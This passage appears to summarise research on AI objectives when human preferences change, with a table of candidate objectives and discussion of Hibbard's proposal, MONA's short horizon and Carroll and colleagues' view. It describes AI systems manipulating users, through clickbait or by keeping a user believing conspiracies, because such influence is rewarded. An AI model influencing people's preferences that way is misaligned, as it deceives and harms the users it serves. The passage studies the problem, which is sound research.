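| Those at each moment, provided the agent doesn't alter how they develop | Often the agent can only do nothing |
| Those of the present moment, ignoring the future | Quick manipulation such as clickbait still pays |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
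| All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the agent at least as good as no agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Hibbard's later proposal, which judges the future by people's original values, belongs in the third row. Such a system would keep serving those values even after people changed, like a tutor who keeps teaching holiday phrases to a pupil who has since discovered that she loves Spanish novels. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him believing in them. Retraining might not help, because he would confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories.

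MONA's short horizon is also only a partial answer. Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it can encourage influence that is rewarded immediately and does harm later. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust over time, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

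Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective is clearly right when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which objective is right. Banning all influence would defeat the purpose of some systems. A good Spanish tutor may change what a pupil enjoys and hopes to do, and that may be much of the reason to have one.
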